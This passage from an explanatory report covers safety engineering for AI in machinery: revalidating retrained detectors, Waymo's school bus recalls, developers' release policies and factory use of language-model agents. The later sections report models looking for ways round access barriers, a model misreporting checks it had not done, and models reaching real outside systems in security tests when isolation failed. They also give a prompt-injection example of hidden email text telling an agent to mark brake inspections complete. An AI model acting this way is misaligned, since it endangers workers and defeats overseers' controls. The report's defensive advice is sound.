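A more serious objection is that an early start benefits the company while other people bear the risk. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test and had no way of knowing that the approaching car was driving itself. Workers have more information, but they may not feel free to refuse a test their employer wants.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They also object that the detailed AI requirements for machinery may not arrive until August 2028, and argue that voluntary standards cannot replace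 legal protection in the meantime.

The paper calls this period a "limbo", which is somewhat too strong because the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply from January 2027. But its point about responsibility is sound, and the outcome of the Uber case supports it. A factory that starts early should keep the pictures, the detector's outputs and the stop signals from every incident, and give the workers' safety representative access to them.

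Companies have two main replies. One is that some evidence only comes from real use, such as how workers behave once the detector lets pallets through. This is true, but it only justifies collecting that evidence with a working scanner in place. The other is that delay can also lead to deaths. This is convincing for the reversing loader, where people may have only the driver's mirrors to protect them, but not for the robot cell, where the scanner already protects them.

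Limiting the scale of a release does not fully answer the objection either. If Waymo cuts a release from a million miles to 100,000, fewer people encounter the cars, but each person who steps in front of one is no better protected. The fairest rule is that the compensating measures must keep each person's risk within the limit for the finished system. Under that rule, the factory could run the robot cell with the scanner while it finished testing the detector, but Uber could not have tested its car with one tired operator and the emergency brakes switched off.

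## Approving updates and retrained models

The plant manager's signature for the robot cell covers one version of the detector. A retrained version may behave differently, so it is a new candidate for approval. Waymo treats its driving software the same way, judging every candidate against its release criteria. Favarò and colleagues define a candidate as a specific combination of hardware and software for one type of vehicle and one use, so a new camera makes a new candidate even if the software stays the same.

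Some old evidence remains valid. Retraining the detector does not alter the brakes, so the timed stops with the heaviest casting still count. For each piece of evidence they reuse, the engineers have to show that the change could not have affected it.

### From change request to sign-off

Suppose the factory replaces its yellow vests with grey overalls, and the developer retrains the detector on pictures of the new clothes.

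| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Change request | The production manager states what is changing, why and when |
| Impact analysis | Engineers list every requirement, device and test result that the new version could affect |
| Choice of tests | They decide which tests to repeat and set the pass marks before they see any results |
| Comparison | The old and new versions process the same pictures and films |
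| Assessment | An independent assessor checks the analysis and the results |
| Sign-off | A manager with enough authority approves the new version by its number |
| Way back | Technicians practise returning the cell to its last safe arrangement |

The 61508 Association says the assessment must start before site work begins, because the work can be dangerous, for instance if a technician bypasses the scanner. The assessment can end only after engineers have revalidated the system "to the extent that it was modified". One assessment is enough for a simple change, but the Association suggests several stages for a change that takes more than a few months. If the plant keeps running during the work, complete validation may not be feasible, and the assessor has to judge whether partial tests are enough. The robot cell can stop for a shift, so its owner has little reason to accept partial tests.

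Rolling back an update also needs some thought. The old detector was trained on pictures of yellow vests, so reinstalling it after the clothes have changed could be more dangerous than keeping the new one. It would be safer to switch the detector off and let the laser scanner stop the arm. If the old version is still suitable, technicians must also restore its confidence threshold and image processing, because nobody has tested the old model with the new settings.

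### Why a small change can need a full retest

In a conventional program, engineers can trace which functions use a changed line of code and retest those. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining can change numbers that affect its answer for every picture. Training also reduces the average error, so the network can get worse at recognising a few crouching workers while getting better at recognising the many who are standing.

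Adelard points out that even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect the model. It concludes that any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to mean completely revalidating the model. Engineers therefore have to keep records of the data, algorithm and training process for each version, as well as the finished model.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. In the invented results below, both versions of the detector process the same 10,000 pictures.

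| People in the picture | Pictures | Missed by old version | Old misses now found | New misses | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 9,000 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Carrying a box | 800 | 32 | 29 | 3 | 6 |
| Crouching | 200 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |

The new version lowers the overall miss rate from 1 to 0.8 per cent but raises the rate for crouching workers from 25 to 35 per cent. The two versions give different results on 50 of the crouching pictures, and the new one is wrong on 35 of those. If the versions were equally good and the pictures independent, the new one would be wrong on 35 or more of the 50 only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The factory should reject the new version.

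A rule that forbids any new miss would block almost every update, including ones that make people safer. The engineers could instead set a limit for each posture and keep a short list of pictures that every version must get right, such as those from past near misses.

A Waymo software release in 2025 caused a failure of this kind on public roads. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that were stopping for a school bus, the software then wrongly treated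 the car as being in the way, and the car drove on.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company linked the fault to 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, but to no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile road test would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing a citation. Staged encounters with school buses would have been a better test. An impact analysis that listed every feature using the new predictions could have shown the need for this test.

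In its report, Waymo does not specify whether the change involved retraining a network. The case is therefore evidence that changing one part can disturb another, but not a good measure of how often retraining does so.

### Which tests and trials still count

The table shows what the robot cell's engineers could keep after retraining the detector for grey overalls, if the camera, computer, arm and control program stay the same.

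| Evidence | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picture tests for every posture, light level and type of clothing | Repeat all of them, and add grey overalls | Any answer may have changed |
| Films of people entering | Run them through the new version, and film new entries | The new version may miss people for longer |
| False stops | Repeat in shadow operation | Pallets may now look more like people |
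| Confidence threshold | Check again | The same score may mean something different |
| Detector's response time | Measure again | The new file may run more slowly |
| Timed stops with the heaviest casting | Keep | The brakes and load are the same |
| Tests with an unplugged or frozen camera | Keep, and repeat one of each | The fault logic is the same, but the installation may have gone wrong |
| Scanner tests | Keep, and check that the detector still cannot delay the scanner | The scanner is the same |

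Suppose the old version completed 2,995 staged entries without a miss, enough to claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Those results don't count as passes for the new version. The engineers can run films of the entries through the new version if the developer did not use them for training, but the films only show people in the old clothes. To make the same claim for people in grey overalls, the engineers need another 2,995 entries by people wearing them, again without a miss.

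They might argue that the old record should at least shorten the new test. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the new version misses fewer than one person in 10,000 needs only

ln(19/9) / (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ 830

clean entries. With 50 per cent prior confidence, the number rises to about 3,270, more than with no prior at all. The old record cannot justify the 90 per cent. Its 2,995 clean entries give only 26 per cent confidence that even the old version missed fewer than one in 10,000, and retraining adds further doubt.

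### When an update makes the owner the manufacturer

A factory that changes a machine can take on the legal duties of its manufacturer. Under the old Machinery Directive, users were often unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that meets three conditions:

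- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

| Change to the robot cell | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The integrator installs a retrained detector, as its original documents planned | No |
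| The owner retrains the detector without such a plan, and the risk does not increase | No |
| The owner retrains it without such a plan, it misses more people, and the cell now needs a scanner wired into a modified safety controller | Yes |
| The owner extends the arm's reach, and a longer fixed fence is enough | No |

Whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. In the third case, the factory would have to declare on its own responsibility that the cell complies and go through the required conformity assessment, which could involve a notified body. If the cell is part of a larger line and the risk assessment shows that the change affects only the cell, the duties cover only the cell. An owner that hires a contractor to retrain the detector should agree with the contractor in advance which of them will take on the manufacturer's role.

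The definition of a substantial change fits guards and brakes better than trained models. A retrained detector could miss twice as many people, making the cell much more dangerous, yet the change might not count as substantial if the remedy is more training instead of a new guard. The factory should decide what to retest based on the risk, whatever the legal category.

### Changes approved in advance

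The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed version. A December 2022 law lets makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, acceptance criteria and release of each update.

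A similar plan for the robot cell could allow retraining for new work clothes if the camera, network design and arm speed stayed the same. It would require test pictures of workers who are not in the training pictures, and set a maximum miss rate for each posture. A version that exceeded any of these rates could not go live. A new camera or a faster arm would fall outside the plan and need full approval.

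Industry has no exact equivalent. The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification excludes changes the manufacturer planned, but it does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and for most robot cells no outside body would review it. A vague statement that "the model may be updated" should not be enough. The AI Act comes closer. For high-risk systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start, but most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. In process plants, IEC 61511 still calls for an assessment of each modification.

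Advance approval has a safety benefit, because a developer facing months of paperwork may leave a known fault in place. But it means approving a method before anyone has seen the result. Waymo's August release of its prediction software would have been approved under a plan that did not include stopped school buses. The robot cell's assessor could save time by approving the test plan once, and still check the results of every update.

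### What should trigger revalidation in service

Even an unchanged model can become unsafe when its surroundings change. Drift is the engineering term for a gradual change in a model's inputs or in what those inputs mean. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-warning program because the change in its patients during the Covid pandemic was causing false alarms.

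Adelard warns that changes to other components or to the operating environment can make old training and test data unsuitable. It wants operators to decide how they will notice these changes, and suggests that AI may be practical only where few changes are likely. The robot cell's owner could use the following triggers.

| Trigger | How the factory notices | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in light or dust | Average brightness and sharpness leave the tested range | Clean the lens or repair the lamps, then repeat the affected picture tests |
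| New camera or lens | The purchasing system blocks the order until an engineer approves it | Repeat the model tests with pictures from the new camera |
| New product on the line | Production planning reports taller pallets or heavier castings | Test for hidden workers and time the stop again |
| More entries | The scanner's count rises from 40 to 80 a day | Halve the permitted miss rate and reassess the detector |

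The camera takes 864,000 pictures a day, so measuring them reveals a change quickly, but it does not show whether the detector is missing more people. Counting misses shows this, but more slowly. In the quieter cell, a detector that misses one entry in 100 should miss only one or two people in three months. If its miss rate doubled, it would miss two or three, which could easily be chance. The factory should therefore act on a clear change in the pictures without waiting for misses to rise.

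Small adjustments to other equipment can matter too. The 61508 Association's list of seemingly simple changes also includes controller tuning and fluid density. An AI program that learned to control a reactor containing a thin liquid may respond too late when the plant switches to a thicker one.

### Waymo's school bus fix after approval

Waymo's field safety committee decided on 30 October 2025 to release an unscheduled correction for the school bus fault. According to NHTSA's recall report, the correction passed validation and reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board decided to conduct a formal recall. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

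The violations continued after that. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 in total by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

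The correction was meant to stop cars from moving off when their software classified them as blocking a bus. In this incident the car moved off after a person's mistake, so the changed software could have passed a retest that covered only the software. Testing the complete service would also have meant showing remote assistants difficult views of school buses and measuring how often they answered wrongly.

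NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes it as a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles that will examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction.

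Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). At the rate of autumn 2025, the fleet would have received about seven in one month of term, so this is good evidence of improvement. But citations miss some cases, including the first known case of the fault. The investigators need Waymo's own records of how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

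On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a lasting fix.

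Withdrawing the function protects people even if the later correction is incomplete. In autumn 2025, Waymo could have kept its cars away from school bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times until it had tested the correction with real buses and remote staff. Some passengers would have had longer journeys or no service at those hours, a modest inconvenience compared with the risk to children crossing the road.

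## General-purpose models bought from outside developers

The robot cell's developer trained the detector for one job in a known kind of place. A factory may also buy access to a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google DeepMind's Gemini, from a developer that knows nothing about the factory. Staff might use it to advise operators, write controller code or plan maintenance. It can also work as an agent that uses other software to take actions, such as ordering a part or rescheduling a job.

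Security agencies advise against involving the model in safety decisions. None of these uses requires that, but each can still affect safety. Suppose the model postpones an inspection of the arm's brakes, and wear weakens them by a fifth. An arm moving at 2 metres a second then takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.4, and a person walking towards it gets 16 centimetres closer in the extra time.

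### How the parties share responsibility

CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to agree on roles with the AI's maker, the supplier of the control system and any integrator, much as companies do when they rent cloud computing. The developer is responsible for the model's general behaviour and its built-in safeguards. The other parties could divide the rest like this:

| Use | Supplier that builds the model into a product | Plant owner |
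|---|---|---|
| Advising operators | Gives the model current plant data and shows the source beside the advice | Tests whether operators notice bad advice in time |
| Writing controller code | States which version of the model writes the code | Has an engineer review the code and test it before it reaches the controller |
| Planning maintenance | Limits which records the model can change | Decides which jobs the model may never postpone |

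A factory that connects a model to its own records without such a supplier takes on both columns.

### What developers test before release

The leading developers' release rules focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets newer laws in California and the EU, also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers, including sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. A bad maintenance plan that led to one worker's death would fall far below these thresholds.

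Developers also test everyday behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, which the company released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the results are relevant to a plant:

| What went wrong in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model met a barrier, such as "access denied", and looked for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| The model caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, despite rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
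| At least one of 15 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These rates don't predict how often the models go wrong in normal use, because the tests use deliberately awkward situations or leave out some of the usual safeguards. They also don't apply to factory work, because the office work took place in applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. A good result there is no evidence that the model can identify which valve must stay open.

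In a separate coding test, Sol misreported its own work about four times as often as Astra. The false reports included checks the model had not done. An engineer who uses either model to write the robot cell's stop logic should therefore read the test log instead of relying on the model's summary.

### Who approves a release

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, internal experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether it is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before general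 release if a model has reached certain dangerous capability levels, and a governance body within the company must find the case adequate.

These arrangements resemble Waymo's and have the same weakness, since most of the people involved work for the company. Anthropic requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Neither condition would normally apply to a model that plans brake inspections.

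### Release while a danger is still in doubt

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is easier than showing that it lacks one, because better instructions or tools might reveal capabilities that the tests missed. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not release the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

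On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level but concluded that new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first, with paying users and outside software developers following within days.

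The 2025 framework called for a halt to development at this level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays the company accepted, including a two-week pause in some training. But the company also set the standard for those safeguards itself and, 25 days after first announcing the doubt, judged that it had met it.

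Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. That month, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI that does AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for its stronger models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

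Under the current policy, Anthropic can also argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. This may be a fair point about the world's total risk, but it does not help a plant owner, because a dangerous robot arm is no safer for the worker beside it when other factories have equally dangerous ones.

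Plants could copy OpenAI's rule about doubt and assume that an agent can reach the robot cell's controller unless their engineers can rule that out.

### Tests on the plant's own work

The owner has to test the plant's hazards, the quality of its records, the habits of its operators and the equipment the model can reach, because the developer's release decision does not cover them.

Researchers have begun to test language models on industrial tasks. AssetOpsBench, which IBM researchers published in 2025, contains more than 140 tasks on equipment such as chillers, in which agents have to combine sensor readings, failure records and work orders. The best model in the original study completed about two thirds of the tasks, but that figure is out of date because models have improved greatly since then. Even a perfect score on chillers would not show that a model can plan maintenance for the arm's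 brakes, but a factory could build similar tasks from its own records.

The engineers could give the model 299 past cases in which the brakes needed prompt attention. If it postpones none of them, the engineers can use the rule for failure-free trials to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it would postpone fewer than one in 100 such cases. Most language models include deliberate randomness, so the engineers should run each case several times, though ten runs of one case do not count as ten cases.

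The pass marks should reflect the hazard. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and the only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. Replacing the arm's brakes too late is more serious than replacing them too early, and a model could meet both targets while occasionally causing a late replacement.

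### Checking that a test is really isolated

Engineers should first try an agent on an isolated copy of the plant's systems, and they must verify the isolation. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. Its checks before release had not indicated such serious misbehaviour, and its first search for affected tests missed one of the four incidents.

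Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not protect the real plant. Before a trial, an engineer should sit at the agent's test computer, log in with the agent's own password, and try to reach the live controllers, the internet and the supplier's maintenance link. Every attempt should fail. The engineer should repeat the check after any network change, and a separate device should record the traffic in case a route opens during the trial.

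One barrier around a test network may not be enough. After an incident of its own, OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one part does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A factory could use both a test network with no cable to the live one and passwords that the live controllers reject.

### Permissions and hidden instructions

Permissions should also be enforced with equipment and passwords rather than left to what the agent has agreed to do. Astra looked for a way round barriers in 19 per cent of test cases, so a written instruction to leave the controller alone is weak protection. The maintenance agent needs to read the brake records and propose dates, but it does not need a password that lets it change the arm's speed. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise recording the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can distinguish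 them from a person's.

An attacker may try to misuse the agent's remaining permissions through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, and can confuse the two. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, that tells the agent to mark every brake inspection as complete.

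The 8.5 per cent success rate against Astra comes from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of success. But a few situations may account for most of the successes, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

The factory can limit the damage by splitting up the work. One model reads the supplier's emails and fills in a form with a part number, a quantity and a delivery date. Ordinary software rejects any other content, and the planning agent receives only the form. An attacker could still falsify the date but could not pass on an order to cancel inspections. Ordinary software should also block any postponement of a brake inspection beyond its safe limit, whatever the agent proposes.

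### Supplier terms, model changes and the off switch

CISA and ASD's ACSC list terms that owners should seek from suppliers whose products contain AI. The table applies them to the maintenance planner.

| Term | What the factory could ask for |
|---|---|
| Details of the AI features and their software components | The supplier names the model and states where it runs |
| Notice of improper advice or actions | The supplier warns the factory if it learns that the planner can skip an inspection |
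| A policy on data use | The supplier may not train models on the factory's records without permission |
| Operation without constant internet access | The planner can run on a computer at the factory |
| Control over AI features | The factory can switch off the planner and keep its ordinary maintenance calendar |

The list does not include a fixed model version or notice before the model changes. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so it can change without any action by the plant's staff. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A factory that knows only the model's name may therefore be using a version it never tested. The owner should ask for a contract that identifies the exact version, guarantees how long it will stay available, and gives the factory enough notice of changes to repeat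 its tests.

The factory could also ask the model the same 50 questions every morning. If a new version gets 1 in 20 such questions wrong, the check has a 92 per cent chance of revealing the change on the first day. If it gets only 1 in 200 wrong, the chance falls to 22 per cent, so the check cannot replace notice of changes from the supplier.

A model's developer can also interrupt its work. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and warns that this monitoring may sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including long ones. Users of OpenAI's own applications may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company's software connects to the model directly, the task stops. An agent entering new inspection dates for 12 machines could therefore be stopped after seven. The maintenance software should save either all 12 changes or none, so that staff do not work from a half-finished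 plan.

A factory that runs a model on its own computers controls the version and avoids these interruptions, but it loses the developer's monitoring and has to protect the computers itself.

The right to switch off the AI planner is useful only if staff can still do its work without it. To check this, the factory could turn off the planner for a week before relying on it, and again every few months, while staff schedule inspections from the ordinary calendar. This would also show whether other systems, such as the one that orders spare brake parts, have come to depend on the planner.
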